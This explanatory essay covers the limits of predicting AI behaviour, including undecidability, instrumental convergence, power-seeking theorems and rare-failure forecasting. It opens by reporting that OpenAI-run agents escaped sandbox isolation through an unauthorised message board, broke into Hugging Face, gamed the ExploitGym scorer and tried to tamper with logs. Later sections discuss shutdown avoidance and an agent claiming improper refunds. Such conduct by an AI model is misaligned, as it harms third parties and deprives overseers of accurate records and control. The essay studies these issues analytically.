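In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had been assigned ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks with an automatic scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what Greenblatt and two METR researchers found. Within four hours, the agents developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheats, which included attempts to tamper with logs.

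About 1,200 agents took part in the exchanges between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI had put them in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate programs from one another, but they communicated through an unauthorised message board. Levine notes that hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking the site, and that this goal came from another AI agent, not a human.

The agents were reading each other's messages, so they can't be counted as hundreds of independent repetitions. If one agent has an idea and 700 others copy it, the idea has arisen once. The agents' persistence is a better sign that the behaviour was not an accident. They kept working towards a higher score for days and tried new approaches when the scorer blocked earlier ones.

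The explanation of the incident changed within weeks. The Decoder, a news site, first reported it as an attempt to steal the solutions to the benchmark, but the investigators' account in August focused on the scorer instead. The investigators could be this specific because the agents had written out their reasoning in readable text, but their access was limited. According to the opening of their report, reposted by the site beSpacific (2026), the three of them worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and OpenAI could redact what they published. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

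The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of this general kind across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had described agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. OpenAI's use of sandboxes suggests it had considered that agents might interfere with one another or with the outside world, but it evidently hadn't expected a thousand of them to find a way to communicate.

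METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, including how the agents' motives arose from training and from the conditions they worked in. That would explain the incidents better than a collection of memorable stories. But to estimate how often agents behave this way, researchers would also need companies to publish how many comparable runs had no such incident.

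## Is a more capable system unpredictable in principle?

The search that produced Thompson's circuit used no knowledge of electronics, but its result still surprised an expert. Some writers make the stronger claim that no person could foresee exactly what a system more capable than people will do.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* holds that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers were weaker players, so they could not predict its exact moves unaided. Similarly, an AI system that designs its own successor would have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe or do.

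Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. If someone could predict those decisions, she could make them herself and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

### Does the proof work?

Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict specific actions. The proof therefore rules out predicting every decision, but not predicting most of them. Suppose a club player correctly predicts 36 of an engine's 40 moves in a game, or 90 per cent. She could still be much the weaker player, because if she played in the engine's place, her own choices for the other four moves could easily lose the game.

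Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than guessing. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence, but the proof doesn't support this. If you take a grandmaster's queen, the grandmaster will almost certainly take yours if it's safe to do so. A beginner might not notice the chance, so the stronger player is easier to predict here.

A reader of the Arbital entry asked whether people could work through Deep Blue's program on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one second per position, a person would need more than six years to work through one second of its search and over 1,100 years for a three-minute move, but would eventually find the same move. The reader concluded that the principle depends on whether intelligence includes speed. If speed doesn't count, this person is as good at chess as Deep Blue,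 so the principle doesn't apply to her. If speed does count, she is less intelligent than Deep Blue but can still predict its move, given enough time.

A person could run a second copy of the program and read the same move off the screen much sooner, without knowing the rules of chess. To see ten moves ahead, she would also need to know the opponent's replies. Yampolskiy could answer that the copy made the prediction and the person only reported it. That saves the proof, but the comparison is then between the superintelligence and a person with all the computers she can use, and the definition of superintelligence doesn't require this combination to be less capable.

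The remaining claim is close to a truism. If someone makes worse decisions than a system does with the same time, information and tools, she can't be foreseeing all of its decisions, because then she could copy them and do just as well.

### Can a system foresee its own decision?

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even a predictor made for one particular system would face difficulties. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain what it will decide before it has deliberated. If a fairly simple procedure could prove that the system's decisions will be safe, the system could run it on itself and be certain in advance, which contradicts the assumption.

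The argument doesn't rule out forecasts that give only probabilities. For example, people are often confident that they won't have ice cream for dinner without having thought about it. The forecasting procedure might also be more complex than the system itself, in which case the system might be unable to use it.

Another problem with the argument is that someone can be certain of a fact about a decision without knowing the decision. A chess engine that considers only legal moves is certain to choose a legal one, and anyone can know this before it starts calculating. Even if the engine had this information, it would still have to decide which legal move to play. A proof of safety therefore only has to establish the right fact about a decision, without predicting the decision itself.

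### Checking every program for harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) starts from a theorem about computers, so its argument doesn't depend on comparing anyone's intelligence. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself stop, and then does the opposite.

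Alfonseca and colleagues suppose there is a checker that can tell whether any program, on any input, will harm people. They then write a program called HaltHarm, which takes a program T and an input I. It first runs T on I, in isolation so that this step can't hurt anyone, and then harms people. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if T stops. The checker could therefore tell whether any program stops on a given input, which Turing proved impossible, so no such checker can exist. They apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program and can take at least one harmful action.

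*Rice's theorem*, from 1953, covers many more properties than harm. It applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. No program can determine in every case whether a given program has such a property. One such property is accepting exactly one password. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't apply to whether a program's description has at most 100 states, since anyone can count them.

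Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, doubts that Rice's theorem applies to containment. On his definition, a contained machine must not leak secrets even while it is working. Suppose one machine writes a secret in its memory, erases it, and then gives the same harmless output as a machine that never wrote the secret down. Someone watching the first machine's memory could learn the secret, so only the second machine is contained, although their outputs are identical. Fox concludes that the theorem does not settle whether a program could identify all contained machines, though he still expects that none could.

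Both theorems apply to questions that have no time limit or that cover infinitely many inputs. Neither rules out predicting what a program will do next. You can find out whether a program will do something within its first million steps by running it for that many steps.

They also don't show that any particular program is beyond analysis. Alfonseca and colleagues use *busy beavers* to illustrate the difficulty. These are the simple machines that write the most symbols before stopping, among all machines with the same number of states. The best five-state machine known in 2016 stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved whether about 40 others ever stop. No program can determine whether a machine ever stops for machines of every size. But in 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining five-state machines and confirmed the record.

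With real neural networks, the main obstacle to prediction is often the amount of computation needed. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites proofs that checking even simple properties is NP-complete for a common type of network, so in the worst cases the time taken by every known method grows extremely fast with the size of the network. For an idealised version of the transformer, the design behind most language models, the memory needed can also grow exponentially.

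### Choosing a program one can analyse

A designer only has to check the program she intends to build. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator, yet engineers make reliable calculators. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made a similar point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), saying that paper's argument doesn't preclude practical work on safety. Software engineers already use checkers that may return "unsure", in which case a designer can rewrite her program until it passes.

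*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that nobody can check every possible AI model. It proposes building models from a limited set of operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring every model to stop after a finite number of steps. This works when combining operations preserves the property that matters. For example, adding even numbers always gives an even number. Safety is harder to preserve, since turning on a gas tap and striking a match can each be safe separately but dangerous together.

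Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They say that formal proofs work only for very restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, while a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this leaves the burden of proof on the designers. They add that language models with external memory can already imitate any computer program.

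But a machine that can run any program may still have properties that are easy to prove. Suppose an engineer connects a general-purpose computer to a cart through a mechanical governor that limits the cart's speed to 10 kilometres an hour. She can prove from the governor alone that the motor will never drive the cart faster than that, whatever program the computer runs. She can't prove from the governor that the cart will never hurt anyone, because that also depends on who is standing in front of it. The containment argument is therefore more persuasive about harm in general than about specific limits. The 2016 draft called containment impossible in principle, while the published abstract by Alfonseca and colleagues says this only of "total containment".

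### Systems without a shortcut

Rice's theorem is about what a program will eventually do. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram discusses the work of following a program step by step. He studies *cellular automata*, rows of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. Under rule 128, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. A block of 101 black cells on a white row therefore loses one cell at each end per step and disappears after 51 steps. You can work this out without drawing the rows in between.

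For some other rules, nobody has found a shortcut. Wolfram calls a system *computationally irreducible* if predicting it takes almost as many steps as the system itself takes. This difficulty remains even if the observer knows the starting point exactly, unlike the difficulty of predicting a chaotic system.

Few systems have been proved irreducible. Wolfram derives irreducibility from a broad hypothesis of his own, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, and says only that his main example "appears to be" irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, knew of a proof for only one of the 256 simplest cellular automaton rules, rule 110. This rule is irreducible because it can carry out any computation, but some of its runs are still easy to predict, such as the one in which all the cells start white and stay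 white.

Some facts about rule 110 are also certain for any starting row. If black is 1 and white is 0, the pattern 01010 can appear in the first row but never in a later one. Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplified descriptions that ignore some of the detail for 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 110.

Irreducibility also doesn't prevent a faster computer from going through the same steps and finishing first. And a system that does a lot of computation isn't necessarily irreducible. In a chess endgame with a king and pawn against a king, an engine might examine thousands of positions before it finds a move that a person knows from a textbook rule. That person may be able to predict the move without repeating the engine's calculation.

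### Must a good predictor be complex?

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved a limit on predictors. He considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s printed by programs. A predictor sees the digits so far and guesses the next one, and it succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg measures both sequences and predictors by their Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces them.

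Every such sequence has a predictor hardly more complex than the sequence itself, because the predictor can run the program that prints it. Some very complex sequences also have simple predictors. For example, if a sequence begins with a million patternless digits and continues with zeros forever, a predictor that always guesses 0 will make no mistakes after the first million digits.

But no predictor succeeds on every sequence. For any predictor p, someone can write a program that runs p on the digits so far and then prints the opposite of its guess, so that p is always wrong. This program needs only p and a short instruction to reverse the guess, so its sequence is at most slightly more complex than p. A predictor that succeeds on *every* sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of roughly n or more:

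K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n. Legg also proves that, above some level of complexity, it is impossible to prove within a given formal system that any particular predictor succeeds on all these sequences, even though such predictors exist. He estimates that this level is around 1,000 bits.

The theorem doesn't show that any particular AI system requires a complex predictor. Legg proves that one short predictor eventually succeeds on every sequence that some program can print in fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> steps for the first n digits, once n is large enough. The predictor tries all programs of up to n bits and uses one that matches the digits so far. But to predict the 101st digit, it would have to run about 2<sup>101</sup> programs for 2<sup>101</sup> steps each, or some 6 × 10<sup>60</sup> steps in total.

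Legg notes that his theorem also holds when complexity includes computing time, which makes it more relevant to real machines. A program that runs a predictor and outputs the opposite of its guess takes only slightly longer than the predictor itself. So no predictor can correctly predict every program that has slightly more time than it does.

The program that reverses the guesses isn't intelligent, and a small child can do the same by raising the other hand when someone predicts aloud which one she will raise. Most optimisers gain nothing by defeating forecasts, but one whose opponent benefits from predicting it might act contrary to the forecasts or choose at random, as Anna does in the poker game.

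### Surprises from weaker systems

Arbital calls a system *cognitively uncontainable* when people can't think of all the strategies it might use. *Vingean unpredictability* is the case where this happens because the system is smarter than they are. Weaker systems such as Thompson's search can be uncontainable too, but Yampolskiy's proof assumes the system is smarter than the predictor, so it doesn't cover them.

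Arbital also describes *strong* uncontainability, where the system uses facts that people don't know, so they wouldn't recognise its solution even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the eleventh century could have understood a plan to cool a house by running cold river water over its surfaces, but they wouldn't have understood a sketch of an air conditioner unless somebody explained it or switched one on.

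| System and observer | Is the system more capable? | Can the observer list the options? | Would the observer recognise the best one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue and an amateur | Yes, at chess | Yes, the legal moves | Often not until later in the game |
| Thompson's search and an engineer | No | There are too many to examine | Only by testing it |
| Modern engineers and an eleventh-century householder | Yes, at cooling houses | No | Not from a sketch |
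| A noughts-and-crosses program and a practised player | No | Yes | Yes |

The scope for strong uncontainability depends on the domain. Yampolskiy quotes an argument from Arbital that human psychology is complicated and only partly understood, so a system might find ways of influencing people that nobody would recognise beforehand. The scope is smaller in chemistry, since even a very intelligent system shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

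A practised player can foresee every strategy available to a noughts and crosses program that can act only on the board, however intelligent the program is or however unusual its search. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, agrees that people can verify such a program from its source code and control it fully.

Knowing the best play isn't always enough to predict the next move, even in tic-tac-toe. All nine opening moves lead to a draw if both players then play well, so a perfect program might open anywhere. To find out which square it picks, an observer has to read the program or watch it play. But if its opponent threatens to complete a row and the program has no winning move, its only good move is to block, so the observer can predict it.

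### Which claim survives?

In a rich domain, where more computing power keeps improving the results, an observer should not expect to predict every action of a strong optimiser exactly without using an amount of computation comparable to the optimiser's own. The observer can do this computation herself or have a machine do it, for example by running a copy of the system.

None of the theorems proves that a particular system, such as a chess engine, has no shortcut for predicting it, but there is a practical reason to believe this. Suppose a program could predict every move of the best engine with a hundredth of the computation. That program would be an equally strong engine that ran 100 times as fast. Its owner could use the time saved to search further ahead, and the improved engine would choose better moves in some positions. The original shortcut would not predict those moves, though it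 would still work for the old engine. Engine developers have a strong incentive to look for such shortcuts, so they would probably already be using one if it existed.

The claim depends on the words "every" and "exactly", since an observer can foresee many single moves, and often the result, with far less work. It also applies to systems that are not very capable. The engineer may be far more intelligent than the program she uses to search 50,000 designs for a robot vacuum cleaner, but unless she finds a shortcut, she has to score the designs to learn which one will score highest.

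## What can be predicted of a system whose actions cannot be?

Before scoring her 50,000 designs, the engineer can predict a minimum score for the winner. If she knows that one design cleans thoroughly and collects 30 grams, the winner will collect at least 30 grams, because the search keeps the design with the highest score. She can predict this because she knows the goal. An observer who doesn't know the goal can instead study the system's past behaviour or count how often it has gone wrong.

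### A floor under performance

Deep Blue's programmers expected it to win without knowing its moves, which is Vingean uncertainty. A more modest prediction requires only that you have a good plan of your own. Arbital calls an agent *efficient* relative to people if it never makes a mistake they can predict. Such an agent will use any tactic a person can think of unless it has found something better, so

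E[U | its plan] ≥ E[U | the best plan you can see].

You can expect a good optimiser to do at least as well on its own objective, on average, as any plan you know of. If you know a route to the airport that takes 40 minutes on average, a good route planner should find one that averages 40 minutes or less, though you don't know which streets it will use. An accident may still make the trip last an hour on a particular day.

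You can predict that a route planner will offer a route at least as good as yours only if it can find your route and judge it correctly. If your route uses a tunnel that opened last week and isn't on the planner's map, the planner may offer a slower one. A reader of Arbital's entry objects that many of the safety problems it discusses are hard precisely because the systems aren't yet efficient, especially at predicting people. Such systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so an observer should check separately for each task whether the system will do at least as well as a person.

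The floor also applies only to the system's own score. The robot that vacuums up 200 grams of soil beats the 30 grams the engineer expected, but it leaves the flat dirtier than before.

If you are wrong about the goal, you may predict the opposite of what happens. Suppose you think a strong engine is playing ordinary chess, but it is playing the variant in which players race to lose their pieces. You predict that it won't let its opponent take its queen for nothing, but it gives the queen away at the first good opportunity. A weak engine might have kept its queen by mistake, so your forecast gets worse as the engine improves. If an engine playing the variant would certainly lose by the ordinary rules, and you are only 90 per cent sure that it is playing ordinary chess, you can't be more than 90 per cent sure that it will win by those rules, however strong it is.

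### Foreseeing the kind but not the instance

Someone who knows a system's goal can often predict what kind of action it will take without predicting which one. Once the engineer asks what besides floor dirt could get into the bin, she can expect the search to find something heavy, even if she hasn't noticed the plant.

When an engineer rules out actions one at a time, a strong optimiser turns to the closest alternative she hasn't ruled out, which Arbital calls the *nearest unblocked strategy*. If she bolts down the plant, the next search may return a robot that empties the fireplace, and if she covers the fireplace, the search after that may return one that empties the litter tray. By then she should be fairly confident that a fourth search will find something else, though she may have no idea what.

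The usefulness of such a forecast depends on how broad the kind is. "The robot will do something that raises its score" is almost certain to be true but doesn't help her prepare. "The robot will collect something heavier than dust" is less certain, but it gives her a reason to fit a sieve over the bin's inlet, which would stop both a lump of soil and a piece of cat litter.

### Means that suit many goals

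Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that an observer can predict some of an intelligent system's behaviour without knowing its goal. A machine that calculates digits of pi will calculate more of them if it is still running tomorrow, and a machine that makes paperclips will make more paperclips, so both have a reason to avoid being switched off. Bostrom's list of means that are useful for many goals also includes keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. His claim that many different agents are likely to pursue these means is the *instrumental convergence* thesis.

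Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a theorem of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. It concerns an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward, and always follows the best policy. For example, a robot might be able to switch itself off for good, or enter a room and settle at either of two places, A and B. In the long run, its best policy is to end up wherever the reward is highest. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three states, and "off" gets the highest reward in only two of them. In the other four, the robot does best by entering the room.

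The proof works by swapping rewards. If an assignment of rewards makes switching off the best choice, exchanging the rewards of "off" and A produces an assignment that makes entering the room best. Different assignments stay different after the swap, so those that favour switching off cannot outnumber those that favour the room, whatever the three rewards are. If the room had 999 places to settle and all the rewards were different, only one assignment in 1,000 would favour switching off. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost ends the game in a single state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others reachable. Most assignments of rewards therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real score.

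Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward in the present state, and V*(s) is the total reward that the best policy collects from that state onwards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, where γ lies between 0 and 1. E is the average over possible rewards. If each reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the power of "off" is 1/2, because the robot must accept whatever reward is there. If the robot can stay at a place in the room or move to the other one, the power of that place is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards.

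The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such policies also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward instead of picking one at random.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we can infer little about a particular agent from results about most reward assignments, because the agent maximises the rewards it has, not rearrangements of them. We could use the theorem to forecast an agent's behaviour only if we believed that training could just as easily have produced the rearranged rewards, which is hard to believe of a robot whose makers trained it to switch off when told.

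Thorstad also shows how much depends on the way we count states. If "off" is replaced with a large network of states called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep, the same kind of count shows that most reward assignments favour entering Dreamland. With eight dream states and two places in the room, the highest of ten different rewards falls on a dream in 80 per cent of assignments. If agents really would go to Dreamland, there is an easy fix for agents that resist shutdown. If they would instead see that the dreams are much alike, counting states is a poor guide to what they will do. The second possibility seems much more plausible, and it also weakens the original argument.

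Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that being useful to have doesn't make something rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Similarly, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk.

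Gallow then asks what an agent would do if its desires were a random sample from all possible desires, including desires about how it gets a result. In a choice between two acts, such desires are equally likely to favour either. With three or more acts, they slightly favour acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act has a certain result, each of two others is a coin toss between two further results, and our uncertainty about how much the agent wants each result follows the same normal distribution. The value of a coin toss is the average of two desires, so it is less likely to be extreme. The certain act is therefore best about 37 per cent of the time, and each of the others about 32 per cent. The certain act is also the most likely to be worst. Gallow proves that in a single choice among n acts, each has a probability of at least 1/2<sup>n−1</sup> of being best, which is 12.5 per cent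 when there are four acts.

Over a series of decisions, Gallow finds two more biases, towards keeping desires unchanged and towards having more choices later. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement or resources as such. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the first, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The bias towards more choices agrees with Turner and colleagues' theorem, but having more choices doesn't always mean having more resources or surviving longer.

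*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the thesis. It shows that power is a convergent goal under several definitions, but proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. It argues that the thesis predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of near-absolute power. That seems reasonable, because an agent with such power could bring about almost anything it wanted, so the gain is more likely to outweigh the drawbacks. But it doesn't follow that an agent would do whatever harm to others was needed to get that power. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

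Instrumental convergence is a weak basis for predicting what a system will do when its goal is unknown, and a better one when the observer knows something about the goal. A system whose only goal is to keep a website running all year has a clear reason to avoid being switched off in March. A system whose only goal is to keep the site running until an operator switches the system off has no such reason.

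### When two models fit the same behaviour

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can learn about a system's beliefs by watching it. They assume the system has an internal model of what causes what, and always takes the decision with the highest expected score according to that model. The observer sees the conditions, the decisions and the results, including some results of every possible decision.

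A system is *grounded* in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of its decisions there are correct. An observer wants to predict what the system will do when something changes. The system is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it would be worse than some other under every internal model that fits the data, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

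In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients fall into five equally common groups, but neither the AI nor the observer can tell which group a patient belongs to. Some patients usually have good blood pressure and others poor. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which makes everyone's blood pressure good. The table gives the results that two possible internal models predict for A and B, in that order, first without the second drug and then with it.

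| Group | Usual blood pressure | Usual result | First model, with the drug | Second model, with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | ill / well | ill / well | ill / well |
| 2 | Poor | ill / well | ill / ill | well / ill |
| 3 | Poor | well / ill | ill / well | well / ill |
| 4 | Good | well / well | well / well | well / well |
| 5 | Poor | ill / ill | ill / well | well / ill |
| Share well | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

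Both models fit everything the observer has seen. Without the second drug, B is the better choice under both. With it, an AI with the first model expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B, so it still chooses B, while an AI with the second model expects 0.8 from A and 0.4 from B, so it switches to A. The models match for groups 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already good, but differ for the other 60 per cent, whom nobody has seen with good blood pressure. Watching the AI treat a million more patients without the second drug therefore wouldn't show which model it has.

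Bellot and colleagues' main theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision: some other decision must do better even if we make the worst assumptions about that one and the best about the decision we want to rule out. In this example, the worst case for B is that every patient whose blood pressure changes stays ill, and the best case for A is that they all get well. The observer can therefore rule out A only if

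P(good pressure and well, with B) > P(good pressure and well, with A) + P(poor pressure),

where all three are shares of the usual patients. The left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so A remains possible. Ruling out B would require 0.2 to exceed 0.4 + 0.6, so B remains possible too. Whenever the condition fails for every decision, Bellot and colleagues can construct internal models that fit the data and lead to different choices.

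The result depends on how much the new conditions resemble the old ones. If 90 per cent of patients usually had good blood pressure, and the share of all patients who both had good pressure and got well was 0.6 with B and 0.2 with A, the left side would be 0.6 and the right side 0.3. The observer could then rule out A, leaving only B. A second theorem shows that data from several environments can narrow the possibilities. A third shows that past behaviour can't rule out any decision if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed and the observer knows nothing about how it changed.

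All this assumes that the observer can see the score the AI is trying to maximise. If the AI has learned some other goal in training, and nobody knows how it relates to the visible score, the data cannot be used to predict what it will do under new conditions. Knowing how the two are related helps a little. In the example, the data guarantee that the AI expects B to do at most 0.4 worse than A, on a scale where the difference runs from −1 to 1. If we know only that the AI counts at least 90 per cent of recovered patients as successes, that limit widens to 0.64.

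These limits apply when an observer knows only the system's behaviour. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer who also knows something about the causes can often do better. For example, if doctors knew that the second drug never changed the effect of either treatment, the usual results would still hold with the drug, and the observer could predict B.

A device that gave B to 60 per cent of patients at random would be easier to predict. If it ignored blood pressure, it would give B to 60 per cent of the patients on the second drug too.

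### What a clean record is worth

Counting failures requires no opinion about the system's goal or its internal model. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all go well is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound is 0.1 per cent, which means that a higher failure rate would have produced such a clean record less than one time in 20. The true rate may be lower, but a company that goes on to handle a million requests could still see about 1,000 failures. To bring the bound down to one in a million, it would need three million clean trials.

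A typical test puts each query to the model once and records whether the model misbehaves. A query with a one in 10,000 chance of producing the unwanted behaviour will almost always look harmless in such a test. To learn more from each trial, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

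They found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. If Q(n) is the level that one query in n reaches, then, for large n,

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n<sup>−k</sup>,

where C and k are constants estimated from the ten highest queries in the test. Suppose one query in 100 reaches a probability of 10<sup>−8</sup>, and one in 1,000 reaches 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, so it should halve again to 2 for one query in 10,000, and to 1 for one in 100,000. The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will bring out the behaviour about 10 per cent of the time, although the test of 1,000 may not have produced a single failure.

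The researchers tried this on older Anthropic models, using queries that asked how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 per cent across all their settings. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, while those from a simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries, were too low 72 per cent of the time.

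But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28 per cent of forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute errors were below 0.02.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, or answers that kept it from being taken offline. They varied the system prompt, the standing instruction a company gives a model, and forecast the highest probability of such an answer under any prompt. The average error was 0.05, against 0.12 for the simpler method. Where no prompt in the test had pushed the probability above one half, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the advantage was smaller in the cases where a forecast matters most. Jones and colleagues warn that a model's answers to such questions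 may not reflect what it does in more open-ended situations.

### When failure depends on conditions

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts the chance that at least one of n new queries will exceed a given level of risk. The calculation is the same as for finding an exploit among random designs: if a share F of queries falls at or below that level, the chance is

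1 − F<sup>n</sup>.

The formula multiplies the probabilities because it treats every query as an independent draw from the same collection. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as test queries, and that attackers don't adapt their queries to the model.

These assumptions suit random failures, such as a memory chip that corrupts one calculation in 10,000 whatever the calculation is. A system that selects its actions according to the conditions it meets may or may not satisfy the assumptions, depending on how the tester chooses those conditions.

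Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy supplies as cheaply as possible. Some suppliers' websites have a fault that refunds an order even after delivery, and the agent claims the refund whenever it can. If 2 per cent of suppliers have the fault and the company tests the agent on 3,000 orders with suppliers drawn at random, it will see about 60 improper refunds. This number is predictable because the company picks the suppliers at random, even though the agent's behaviour isn't random.

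If the company instead runs all 3,000 tests on a mock website without the fault, it will see no improper refunds and calculate an upper bound of 0.1 per cent. The rate with real suppliers will be 2 per cent, or 20 times the bound. More tests on the mock website would lower the bound without changing the real rate.

Random sampling can also miss a failure that the agent will find, because the agent chooses its own conditions. Suppose one supplier in 10,000 has a fault that refunds orders in full, so its goods cost nothing. A test with 3,000 random suppliers will probably miss the fault. An agent that searches 50,000 suppliers for the lowest price will almost certainly find it, and will order from the faulty suppliers whenever they stock what it needs. A failure that affects 0.01 per cent of random orders could then affect nearly all of the agent's orders.

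Shared conditions can also make many copies of a system fail at once. If 1,000 delivery robots each break down independently on one day in 1,000, an average of one breaks down each day, and the chance of ten or more breaking down on the same day is roughly one in ten million. If they instead break down because of a kind of weather that occurs on one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but they all break down on the same day. Testing 1,000 robots for three days gives 3,000 results but covers only three days' weather, so it has a 99.7 per cent chance of missing the weather that causes the breakdowns.

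Testers can also search for conditions that produce a failure instead of sampling conditions. Jones and colleagues point out that this may turn up failures too rare to matter in use, and may miss others because the testers searched in the wrong place. For the purchasing agent, even a fault at one supplier in 10,000 matters, because the agent is searching too and may find it. A tester who knows that the agent's goal is to spend as little as possible can start by asking how an order might cost nothing.

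## Are the failures of present AI systems scattered or systematic?

The purchasing agent that claims a refund from every supplier with the website fault makes the same error whenever it meets the same conditions. A different agent might mistype one order in 50, sometimes asking for too much and sometimes for too little. Both fail on 2 per cent of orders, but only the first agent's errors all have the same effect. Researchers have begun to measure whether language models fail more like the first agent or the second. To interpret their results, we have to separate the randomness in how a model generates text from the question of whether its errors share a direction.

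### Where chance enters a language model

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually draws one at random with those probabilities. A setting called the *temperature*, T, adjusts the draw by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives "Canberra" a probability of 90 per cent and "Sydney" 10 per cent. At a temperature of 1, it answers "Sydney" in one run in ten, and at 0.5, in about one run in 80. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which here is "Canberra".

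When a model's errors on a question are systematic, random sampling determines which runs go wrong, but every wrong run gives the same answer. If the same model multiplies two long numbers and gets a different wrong product each time, its errors are scattered, even though the software samples the digits in the same way.

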